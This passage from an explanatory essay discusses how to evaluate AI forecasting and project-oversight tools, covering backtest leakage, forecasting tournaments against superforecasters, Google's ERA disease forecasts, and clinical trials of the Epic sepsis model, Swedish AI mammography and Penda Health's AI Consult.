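This method is slow. If a model's training data end in June 2026, an evaluator in December can follow projects for only six months, and many failures take years. The wait starts again with each new model. Ma and colleagues also warn that a developer's stated cutoff is only an approximation, because the real one can vary by topic, so it is sensible to leave a gap of several months between the stated cutoff and the as-of date.

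With an older model, an evaluator can follow projects for longer after the training data end. GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023, so by December 2026 an evaluator could have followed projects for about three years. But older models are usually weaker. In Chi and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o answered 59.3 per cent of questions correctly with a search tool, while the newer models scored between 67 and 74 per cent, although each model had a different set of questions.

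For events before 2023, the choice of models is much worse, since Yan and colleagues' DatedGPT models are far too small to analyse a project file. Using any old model also means testing a different tool from the one for sale, so a poor result may only reflect the old model's weakness. A good result is more informative, because it shows that a model can find the danger using the tool's instructions and documents, without any memory of the outcome.

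Obscure cases make all three methods easier. A model has probably never read about a local government's delayed payroll system, even if the delay happened before its training cutoff.

### A protocol for testing an oversight tool

Suppose a government agency wants to test a tool that reads project files and predicts failure. It is December 2026, and the tool's model has a training cutoff at the end of 2024. The agency could run the test like this:

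1. **Fix the date and the list.** A records officer takes a backup of the agency's project register from 1 June 2025, which lists 2,000 active projects. Using one date for all of them prevents anyone from choosing the day before each project went wrong. A project counts as a failure if the agency cancelled it or raised its budget by more than half within the next 18 months. By this definition, 60 projects failed.
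2. **Draw the cases.** The officer takes all 60 failures and finds a matched non-failure for each, with a similar size, type, stage and official risk rating on 1 June 2025. The officer also draws 300 projects at random from the 1,940 that did not fail. Each case gets a number, and the officer takes no part in the grading.
3. **Keep the full record.** The tool receives everything that had reached the project's files by 1 June, in the order it arrived. This includes complaints that came to nothing, and figures as people first reported them, before any later corrections. The documents come from the backup, because staff may have edited the current files.
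4. **Fix the warning criterion.** A warning means a probability of at least 20 per cent that the project will fail within 18 months. The tool must also choose the most likely cause from a fixed list, such as funding, suppliers or technical faults. The developer cannot change any settings after the test starts.
5. **Add human reports.** Experienced managers from another agency read the files of the 60 failures and their 60 matches, and answer the same questions on the same form. An editor gives all the reports the same layout and length, so that the style doesn't reveal which ones came from the tool.
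6. **Grade blind.** Graders judge whether the file supports each report's reasons and whether the reasons are specific enough to act on. They don't know the outcome or the author. The officer adds the outcomes only after the graders have submitted their scores.

The random sample shows how many false alarms the agency should expect, while the matched projects show whether the tool adds anything to the official risk rating. A tool that only copied the rating would warn equally often about the failures and their matches.

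Suppose the tool produces these results:

| Group | Projects | Warnings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| Matched non-failures | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| Random sample of projects that did not fail | 300 | 30 | 10% |

Across the whole register, the tool would give 36 correct warnings and about 194 false ones (10 per cent of 1,940), a precision of about 16 per cent. If the evaluator had used only the failures and their matches, the precision would have seemed to be 60 per cent (36 of 60 warnings).

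The tool also warned about the failures 20 percentage points more often than about their matches. With only 60 projects in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 38 points. The agency would have good reason to think that the tool adds something to the official rating, but it would not know how much.

The human reports show whether the tool is better than what the agency could already do. Suppose the managers warned about 33 of the failures and 15 of the matched projects. The tool would then have caught 3 more failures and raised 9 more false alarms. Comparing the tool and the managers on the same projects makes the test more sensitive, because some projects are much harder to judge than others. In Murphy's forecasting tests, question difficulty accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in scores.

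The evaluator should also check whether the outcomes stayed hidden. Lawyers may have kept more records for failed projects, for example, so the size of a file could give away the result. The evaluator can test a simple model on the titles and file sizes, ask the tool about each project without its file, and ask graders to guess which reports came from the tool. If the graders guess correctly much more than half the time, the grading wasn't blind.

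The fixed list of causes helps show whether the tool was right for the right reason. If a tool warned that a project would fail because a supplier would go bankrupt, and the project instead failed because of a software fault, the tool would get credit for the warning but not for the cause. When Chi and colleagues had AI agents draw a diagram of the events that would lead to the outcome, the agents answered 64.4 per cent of questions correctly but included only 9.8 per cent of the most important events. The scoring was strict because an event had to match in both wording and date.

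### What hiding the outcome cannot fix

Some projects in the register may have succeeded because somebody noticed a serious problem in July 2025 and fixed it. A tool that warned about one of these projects on 1 June would have been right, but the test would record a false alarm. The evaluator could look for such fixes in the later files, but a person would have to judge whether the project would otherwise have failed.

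The agency can also use each set of cases only a few times. If the developer sees the results, adjusts the tool and runs it again, the tool will gradually fit those 420 projects. The agency would need to hold back some cases or draw new ones from a later register.

Most of the 60 failures would be cancelled or over-budget projects, and perhaps none would have killed anyone. Success on these cases is some evidence that the tool can read a file and judge risk. It is weaker evidence that the tool would recognize the risk of a rare disaster, whose warning signs may be quite different. An agency that has one disaster every ten years cannot collect enough of them to test this.

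The largest unsolved problem is that famous cases remain recognisable even with the names hidden. Suppose an evaluator treats the first 25 shuttle flights as a small register and takes the records from the day before each launch, with all names removed. A model that reads about rubber seals in a rocket on a freezing night will probably still recognise *Challenger*, and so will most human graders. Using an older model can't solve this, because no capable model has training data that ends before 1986.

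## Testing on events that have not happened yet

In a prospective test, the evaluator records the tool's output before the outcome exists, for example a month before a launch. The model cannot have learned the outcome in training, as it could have with *Challenger*, and the outcome cannot have influenced the documents or the choice of cases. A grader could still read too much into a vague warning afterwards, so evaluators ask for numerical probabilities on precisely worded questions.

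### How a forecasting tournament works

Metaculus runs regular tournaments for AI "bots", programs that forecast without human help. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the one that ran from January to April 2026, in which 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus released a question every two hours and closed it after an hour and a half, so a bot could use only what people knew then and could not change its answer later. Ten professional forecasters with strong records answered 99 of the same questions and had three days for each. Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots.

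A tournament needs a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. One such rule is the Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose a tool's best estimate is a 10 per cent chance of failure. If it reports 10 per cent, its expected score is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1², or 0.09. Reporting zero would give 0.10, and reporting 30 per cent would give 0.13. Paleka and colleagues warn against relying on simple accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50 per cent. Under that rule, the tool would do equally well by reporting 1 per cent or 49 per cent.

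Metaculus compares its bots with the professionals using a head-to-head score. For an event that happens, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the bots gave the event 40 per cent and the professionals gave it 50, the bots score −22. A score of zero means the two did equally well.

A forecasting score means little without a comparison, and the easiest comparison is with a simple rule. About 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus's main site end in "no". A forecaster who gave "yes" a 30 per cent chance every time would have had a Brier score of about 0.22 on the spring tournament's yes-or-no questions. For an oversight tool, the simple rule might be to use the base rate of failure or the agency's existing risk rating. If the tool beats that rule, evaluators can then compare it with a crowd, a betting market or experienced managers.

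Modern forecasting tournaments grew out of research for American intelligence agencies. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds that research, had university teams compete to forecast hundreds of world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won so clearly that IARPA dropped the other teams after two years. The project's main finding was that some people are consistently better at forecasting than others. It named the top 2 per cent of its volunteers superforecasters, and most of them stayed near the top the following year, which would have been very unlikely by luck alone.

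### How AI compares with expert forecasters

Many early claims that AI had matched superforecasters came from backtests. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, describes a system that scored 0.108 in a backtest, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters. The system's live test covered only 64 betting markets, which its developers said was too few to distinguish its performance from the market's.

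Tests on future events have since produced results that match the earlier claims. ForecastBench regularly adds new questions, half generated from data such as share prices and conflict records, and half taken from forecasting and betting sites. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had reported that superforecasters were 0.017 Brier points ahead and estimated that AI would catch up in November 2026. The institute's later *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 the accuracy of several systems was already statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI.

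However, the superforecasters had last answered ForecastBench's questions in 2024. The institute compares them with newer AI systems by adjusting for the difficulty of each question, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, objected in *Not So Fast* that an old human score is not the same as live competition from humans. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

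Metaculus's tournament avoids this problem because people and bots answer the same questions in the same week. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that the professionals had beaten a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. By the formula, the probability the bots typically gave to what happened was about 18 per cent lower than the professionals' in 2025, and about 0.3 per cent lower in summer 2026.

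The best individual people may still have an edge over the bots, since four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot in the summer tournament. A small average difference also doesn't prove that bots and people forecast equally well. In the spring, the bots were 1.25 points behind, but the plausible range ran from 4.9 points behind to 2.4 points ahead.

In another live competition, the Metaculus Cup, people and bots appear on one leaderboard. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on 20 August 2026 a bot called laertes was first with 661 points, the best person had 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. The competition was still running, and de Neufville works with a company that makes forecasting bots. But a year earlier he had written that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters.

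Most of these leading systems are specialised. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimated in November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind them.

### One line of AI systems tested both ways

Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) shows how much the results of a backtest and a live test can differ. ERA is designed to write scientific software. A language model writes a program, the system scores it on data, and the model then repeatedly revises the most promising versions.

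One of the problems in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) was forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions. Research teams across the United States submit such forecasts every week to a hub run with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which combines them into a single forecast, called an ensemble, that is hard to beat. Google's researchers tested their system, ERA, on the 2024/25 season after the season had ended, with forecasts for 52 states and territories up to three weeks ahead.

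ERA's forecasts averaged 25.9 on the weighted interval score, 11 per cent better than the CDC ensemble's 29.1. Each forecast gives a set of ranges for the number of admissions, and the score penalises ranges that are too wide or that miss the true number, so lower is better.

Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, traced almost all of this gain to corrected data. Hospitals often report late or reclassify patients, so a week's count can change considerably afterwards. Suppose a state first reports 60 admissions for Christmas week, and late reports raise the figure to 100. A team forecasting at New Year sees 60 and expects a quiet January, while a program tested on the same forecast the following summer starts from 100. Every figure the program reads is dated before the forecast, but the corrected count was not available to anyone at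 New Year.

ERA had the corrected figures, while the CDC ensemble had made its forecasts live from the provisional ones. Google's researchers acknowledged ignoring this difference, but still attributed the improvement to better forecasting. They shared the forecasts when Bracher and Funk asked for them to check that claim.

Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by how much the latest available figure later changed:

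| Later change in the latest figure | Share of forecasts | ERA's improvement on the CDC ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | None |
| 1–5% | 21% | 8% |
| 5–10% | 20% | 5% |
| 10–25% | 22% | 10% |
| More than 25% | 18% | 31% |

ERA and the ensemble were equally good where the data had hardly changed. The nine largest corrections, out of 1,430 combinations of state and week, accounted for 20 per cent of ERA's total advantage. Forecasts made on 28 December 2024, during the holidays, accounted for 28 per cent.

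ERA might also have had a small real advantage. Weeks with large corrections are probably the hardest to forecast, so a better method could improve most in those weeks. The 8 per cent improvement in the second row is also large for such small corrections, although it fell to 5 per cent when Bracher and Funk sorted by the number of admissions changed. A test on corrected data cannot separate such an advantage from the effect of the leak.

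Google then tested a reworked version live, submitting weekly flu forecasts from November 2025 and soon adding COVID-19 and RSV, another respiratory virus. In April 2026 Google Research (2026) reported that these forecasts were at or near the top of the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner et al., 2026) found that the new system consistently matched or beat the CDC ensembles over the season. According to Bracher and Funk, it led the rankings for all three diseases. The professor who runs the flu and COVID-19 leaderboards also worked on the project, but Google had to submit each forecast before the admissions happened, so nobody could adjust the forecasts to fit the outcome.

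The live success doesn't validate the 11 per cent figure. The reworked system combined many programs where the original had selected one, and Bracher and Funk note that a forecaster's relative performance can vary greatly between seasons. But anyone who had dismissed ERA because of its flawed backtest would have missed a very good forecaster. A flawed backtest leaves a tool's value unknown. Similarly, Primer's account of Manda Bay is poor evidence for the software but no evidence against it.

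Corrected figures could mislead an evaluator of oversight tools in the same way. Paleka and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after an accounting scandal. Enron drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer hold the original figures. An evaluator who took Enron's accounts from such a database would be testing a fraud-detection tool on figures already corrected for much of the fraud.

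### Slow results and few failures

The main drawback of a prospective test is the wait. Metaculus stopped accepting forecasts for its spring tournament in April 2026, and *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), which analyzes the results, came out in September. A flu season takes half a year, and a construction project may take ten years. By then the developer will have replaced the model several times. Metaculus lets competitors update their bots during a tournament, which suits a contest between developers, but an agency that wants to know how well one version works has to keep that version unchanged.

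Rare failures make the wait much longer. Suppose an evaluator follows 200 organisations, each with a 1 per cent chance of collapse in any year. On average two will collapse each year, and there is a 13 per cent chance that none will. If two do collapse, a tool with a hit rate of only 22 per cent would still catch both about 5 per cent of the time. To observe 60 failures, the evaluator would need to follow 200 organisations for about 30 years or 6,000 for about one year.

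The usual measures are also not very informative about rare events. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time, and so on for other probabilities. A tool that gave each of the 200 organisations a 1 per cent chance of collapse would be perfectly calibrated if two collapsed, but it would not have warned anyone.

An average Brier score can favour the wrong tool. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions that are like coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5 per cent chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but answers 50 per cent on the coin tosses, and scores 0.125. Another has no skill at rare events but does somewhat better on the coin tosses, and scores about 0.10 (lower is better). An agency worried about disasters should want the first forecaster, so it needs separate results for rare events.

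### Lucky bets and borrowed forecasts

A live leaderboard can reward overconfident forecasts when many questions depend on the same event. Suppose a tournament asks whether each of 40 building firms will fail. All of them will fail if there is a recession, which has a 50 per cent chance of happening, and all will survive if there isn't. A tool that correctly answers 50 per cent for every firm scores 0.25 either way, where lower is better. A tool that answers 95 per cent scores 0.0025 if there is a recession and about 0.90 if there isn't. The overconfident tool does much worse on average but beats the accurate one half the time. If another tool answers 5 per cent for every firm, one of the two overconfident tools will always come first.

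Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he had structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning. A developer could do the same by accident, since a tool that warns too readily will look very good in a year with many failures.

Metaculus gives less weight to some questions that are likely to have related answers. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, because a bet that succeeds by luck in one period is unlikely to succeed in all of them. Elections show why this is necessary, since a national swing towards one party affects all the races at once. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reported a provisional Brier score of 0.086 for superforecasters across 16 races, compared with 0.101 for Polymarket. The superforecasters had been more confident than the market in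 the winning Democrats in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan. Because a swing could affect all these races together, 16 results from one night are much weaker evidence than 16 unrelated ones.

A tool can also do well by copying people. ForecastBench shows its entrants a recent price for each question taken from a betting or forecasting site. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum analysis of scores up to August 2026, found that three-quarters of the leaderboard's entries (204 of 273) did no better on these questions than they would have by submitting the price unchanged. On an index where always answering 50 per cent scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, ForecastBench's own basic models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9.

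Cassi's best system and the superforecasters beat the copied market price by 5.7 and 4.7 points, respectively. The superforecasters had also seen prices. Dominus also cautions that a forecast close to the market price might have come from independent reasoning.

An oversight tool can copy similar material, since project files often contain an official risk rating, an auditor's comments and emails from worried engineers. A tool that repeated these as a probability could score very well without giving managers any new information. An evaluator could run the tool twice, with and without the official rating, and compare both results with the rating alone. The tool adds something only if its predictions with the rating are more accurate than the rating alone.

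### Warnings that prevent the failure

A warning is supposed to change what happens, unlike a forecast of Tesla's sales. Suppose a tool correctly gives 20 projects a 50 per cent chance of failure. If nobody acts, about 10 will fail. If managers intervene in 10 of them and cut each one's risk to 10 per cent, only about 6 of the 20 will fail, and the tool will seem to have overestimated the risk. Its score will fall further if the managers respond more effectively. A warning can also cause the failure it predicts, for example if lenders hear that a company is in trouble and withdraw their money.

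The evaluator can avoid both effects by sealing the forecasts until the outcomes are known. Sealing is reasonable for forecasts of late deliveries and modest overspending, but hard to defend if the tool gives a bridge a 40 per cent chance of collapse. The evaluator could agree in advance to reveal any warning that involves a danger to life and leave those cases out of the score, but the score would then exclude the warnings the agency cares about most.

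The evaluator can also ask a conditional question, such as how likely the project is to fail if managers make no changes by March, and then score only the projects that managers left alone. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Experts at the institute expected the systems to improve gradually but thought they were still behind superforecasters.

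Even a perfect answer to a conditional question may mislead, because managers tend to leave alone the projects that look safe. The low failure rate of those projects would not show how the projects that managers helped would have fared without help. The institute is studying this problem in Freeciv, a strategy computer game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and compare the results. An agency cannot replay a project, but it can randomly choose which managers see the warnings.

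### Near misses and smaller setbacks

If disasters are too rare to test the tool on, an evaluator can use more common events that often come before them, such as missed deadlines, failed inspections and near misses. Suppose 40 of the 200 organisations miss a major deadline during the year. If the tool predicts 24 of these, its hit rate for missed deadlines is 60 per cent, give or take about 15 points, which is far more precise than a hit rate based on two collapses.

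But a tool that predicts setbacks well can still predict disasters poorly. Even if both collapses are among the 40 organisations that miss a deadline, a tool that predicted every missed deadline perfectly would flag all 40 to find those 2, a precision of 5 per cent for collapses.

The space shuttle shows how misleading a substitute can be. By the time of *Challenger*, damage at the nozzle joint was so common that a tool could have predicted it on nearly every flight and been right. An evaluator would have learned almost nothing from that record about cold weather or the joint that failed. Hot gas passing the first O-ring in a joint of the kind that failed would have been a better substitute, because it was a step towards the disaster. But it was much rarer, so the evaluator would have had fewer events to count.

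Near misses are also an unreliable measure because they are counted only if somebody reports them. A careful organisation may record 50 in a year, while a careless one records 3. A tool that predicts the number of reports could therefore give its strongest warnings to the safest organisations. It is fairer to test on events that leave a record even if nobody wants to report them, such as a supplier's bankruptcy or a failed external inspection.

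Before relying on a substitute, the evaluator should check that it preceded past failures more often than past successes. If the link is strong, the substitute can help an agency reject a weak tool within a year, but it won't show how well a good tool detects the rarest disasters.

### Choosing what to ask

A high score in a well-run tournament is strong evidence that a tool can gather public information and turn it into sensible probabilities. It is weaker evidence that the tool can judge what is happening inside an organisation. In one early count, about half of ForecastBench's questions came from a database of armed conflicts and followed a few fixed templates, and questions from betting sites tend to be about sport, cryptocurrency and American politics. Forecasters who are good in general can also be poor in a particular field. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters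 have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year.

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports a similar pattern in crowd forecasts. Across about a million questions and contracts, events happened about as often as crowds predicted, but forecasts were consistently too high or too low in some highly consequential areas.

Tournaments also don't test a large part of an oversight tool's job, choosing what to ask about, because the organisers write the questions. A tool might give an excellent answer to "Will this supplier go bankrupt by June?" even if it would never have flagged the supplier without being asked.

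An evaluator could test this by having the tool write its own questions. At the start of each quarter, the tool would list the ten most serious things that might go wrong in an agency, each with a probability, a deadline and a rule for deciding whether it happened. Experienced managers would write their own lists separately. At the end of the quarter, people who had seen none of the lists would write down the ten worst things that had happened. Other graders, who didn't know which list came from the tool, would then count how many of those events appeared on each list.

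The count has to be the main score, because a tool that chooses its own questions can get a very good Brier score by asking easy ones, such as whether the head office will still be standing in June, and answering with 99 per cent confidence. The limit of ten matters too, since a list of 500 dangers would include nearly everything. If the managers named four of the ten events and the tool named five, the agency would want to know how many events both had named. A tool that named only three could still be useful if the managers had missed all of them.

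## Trials inside working organisations

A tool can forecast well in a tournament and still be useless in an organisation, because the people there may ignore its warnings or already know about the danger. An organisation can check whether the tool helps by running it on live cases of its own, in one of two ways.

In silent running, the tool works on current cases but the people handling them never see its output. This measures the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the number of alerts staff would have to deal with. In a randomised trial, evaluators randomly assign the tool to some teams or cases and compare what happens with and without it. This tests whether people make better decisions with the tool and whether fewer things go wrong.

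Hospitals and clinics have done both on a large scale.

### Silent running

Silent running can reveal that a tool fails on current cases before anyone relies on it. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether an infant has a blocked kidney. Researchers measured its accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. The model scored 0.90 during development but 0.50 on new patients, which is no better than guessing.

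The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was blocked, and the format of the images had changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients. Clinicians had not seen the predictions, so the early failure could not affect anyone's treatment.

An oversight tool could fail in the same way if an agency changed the template for its progress reports. A test on old project files would miss this, even if the evaluator had hidden every outcome.

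*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* reports that silent trials get less attention than either software development or clinical trials. Associate Professor McCradden, who worked on the review, says in the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* that she would like silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt an AI tool.

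### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for medical records, released a model that predicts sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a 2021 study in which the university's researchers found an AUC of only 0.63 at their own hospital. They examined 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

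The model flagged 843 of the patients with sepsis, or 33 per cent. It also flagged about 6,100 patients who didn't have sepsis, so only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had the condition. Doctors had already given antibiotics promptly to all but 183 of the 843. Staff would therefore have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whom the doctors had been slow to treat.

Most of the gap between Epic's figures and the hospital's came from how they defined sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said the model had therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. He added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not the useful one for hospitals or patients.

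A project tool could have the same flaw. If its developer dated each failure to the day managers called in a rescue team, the tool could score well by detecting that managers were already worried.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses complained that there were too many. The pandemic may have made the model less accurate by changing the mix of patients. But many patients were also very ill, and even correct alerts can disrupt a ward that has no staff to spare.

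Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Staff saw alerts from the new version while the old one ran silently on the same patients:

| | Old version | New version |
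|---|---|---|
| AUC at the four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Precision, with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

This time the developer's figures, 0.83 to 0.86, held up well. But the threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of cases ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. Staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate.

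The new version's results may also look slightly better than they should because clinicians could see its alerts. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture, and an alert could prompt a clinician to order both. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version.

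### AI in Swedish breast screening

Silent running can't show whether people will use a tool well. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 105,934 Swedish women that measured this directly. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and it also helped them look for cancer.

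Radiologists using AI found 80.5 per cent of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. The false-alarm rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups. The researchers followed the women until the next screening or for two years, because calculating the detection rates required counting the cancers that screening had missed.

Cancers that appeared in that time were 12 per cent less common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). The trial included about 106,000 women, but this comparison depended on roughly 175 cancers. The difference was not statistically significant, and the plausible range ran from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The researchers set out to show that AI support would not increase these cancers by more than 20 per cent, and they did. But ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*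 overstated the result by reporting that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12 per cent.

Many earlier studies of AI in breast screening were much smaller. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* mentions reader studies of 320 to 720 cases, in which radiologists examined sets with extra cancers added. In Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, half the cases were cancers. In the Swedish trial, only about 7 women in 1,000 had cancer.

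Adding cancers to the test set inflates precision, as too many failures do in any test, but it can also change how the radiologists behave. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* calls this a "laboratory effect". Radiologists who know that a set contains many cancers tend to raise more alarms than they would at work, while the AI probably behaves the same, so the comparison can make the radiologists look worse than they are. A review board that knows half of its test files describe failures may likewise become more suspicious.

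Screening sets with added cancers are still useful for comparing two ways of working. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* states that its rates of corrected errors should not be taken as estimates for ordinary screening. But it compared the same radiologists under randomly assigned conditions, so extra vigilance should have affected all conditions about equally.

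### AI advice in Nairobi clinics

AI Consult is probably the AI tool most like an oversight tool. It reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built it using OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green mark means the tool found no problem, and a yellow one offers optional advice. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but need not act on it.

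In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. They randomly assigned half of the clinicians at each clinic to get the tool. For the others it ran silently, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have received.

Independent doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool. Over the main seven weeks, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits.

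At first, clinicians mostly ignored the alerts. In both groups, 35 to 40 per cent of visits ended with a red problem unresolved, although only one group could see the alerts. Penda then appointed respected colleagues to promote the tool and told each clinician how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red problem fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent among those without it.

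The reduction in treatment errors was only 4 per cent in the first month, which could easily have been chance. Penda had also fixed slow software that month, so coaching may not explain all of the later improvement. Either way, a silent run would have shown the same accurate alerts in both periods, but not the change in how clinicians responded to them.

The doctors based their ratings on written notes, so a tool that prompts people to write fuller notes can make their care look better than it is. Two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only moderately more often than chance about whether it contained an error. OpenAI also paid for the study and helped to analyse it. Ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model showed a 22 per cent reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13 per cent in the doctors' ratings.

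A second trial in the same network measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinicians and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed more urgent care or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

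Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23 per cent, but the plausible range was from a 45 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase. The adjustment mattered because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the tool group and 24 in the other.

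The tool did improve the clinicians' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans, as rated by experts. So both trials found that it improves what clinicians write and decide, but neither showed that patients recover better. Many patients probably recover even after a clinician makes a mistake, so even good warnings would do little to improve recovery rates. The second trial also began four days after the first study ended, so some clinicians in its control group had probably already used the tool and learned from it.

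Clinicians in the second trial had no extra incentives to use the tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and judged about 92 per cent of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20 per cent of the alerts fully and 57 per cent partly, and ignored 23 per cent. The laboratory experiments on AI advice had found a similar gap between the information a model can provide and what people do with it.

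### How projects differ from patients

An audit office or safety board can copy these methods but may not get the same results. In the first Penda study, a typical clinician saw about 400 patients in 11 weeks, and in the second trial, outcomes were known within 14 days. A project manager might run three projects in a year and wait much longer to learn how they end.

Doctors also know what to do when a sepsis warning is right, because antibiotics and fluids are standard treatment. The remedy for a failing software project is often unclear, so an equally accurate warning might prevent fewer losses.

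Projects differ from one another more than patients do. A tool trained on thousands of sepsis cases can learn which signs usually precede it, while a tunnel and a payroll system may fail for different reasons. Even for sepsis, the Epic model needed very different thresholds at different hospitals. An agency should therefore run a tool silently on its own projects for a while, however well the tool performed elsewhere.

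Keeping the groups in a trial separate is also harder. Clinicians mostly work alone with patients, but the managers of a large project meet constantly. If one of them gets a warning, the others will probably hear about it. A trial would normally have to randomise whole offices, which reduces the number of independent comparisons.

### A staggered trial for an audit office

An audit office could solve part of this problem by introducing the tool to a few offices at a time, in random order. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* sets out such a plan for 45 hospital wards. A simple electronic alert ran in all of them from the start, but staff could not see it. Every two months, the alerts were to become visible in five more wards, until staff in all 45 could see them. The plan called for 65,250 patients, with deaths in hospital within 90 days as the main outcome.

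Suppose a national audit office oversees 40 local authorities, and each has about 20 new projects to review every six months. The tool reads every project's file from the first day. The office divides the authorities at random into five groups of eight and reveals the tool's warnings to one more group every six months:

| Group | Months 1–6 | 7–12 | 13–18 | 19–24 | 25–30 | 31–36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
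| A | Sealed | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| B | Sealed | Sealed | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| C | Sealed | Sealed | Sealed | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| D | Sealed | Sealed | Sealed | Sealed | Visible | Visible |
| E | Sealed | Sealed | Sealed | Sealed | Sealed | Visible |

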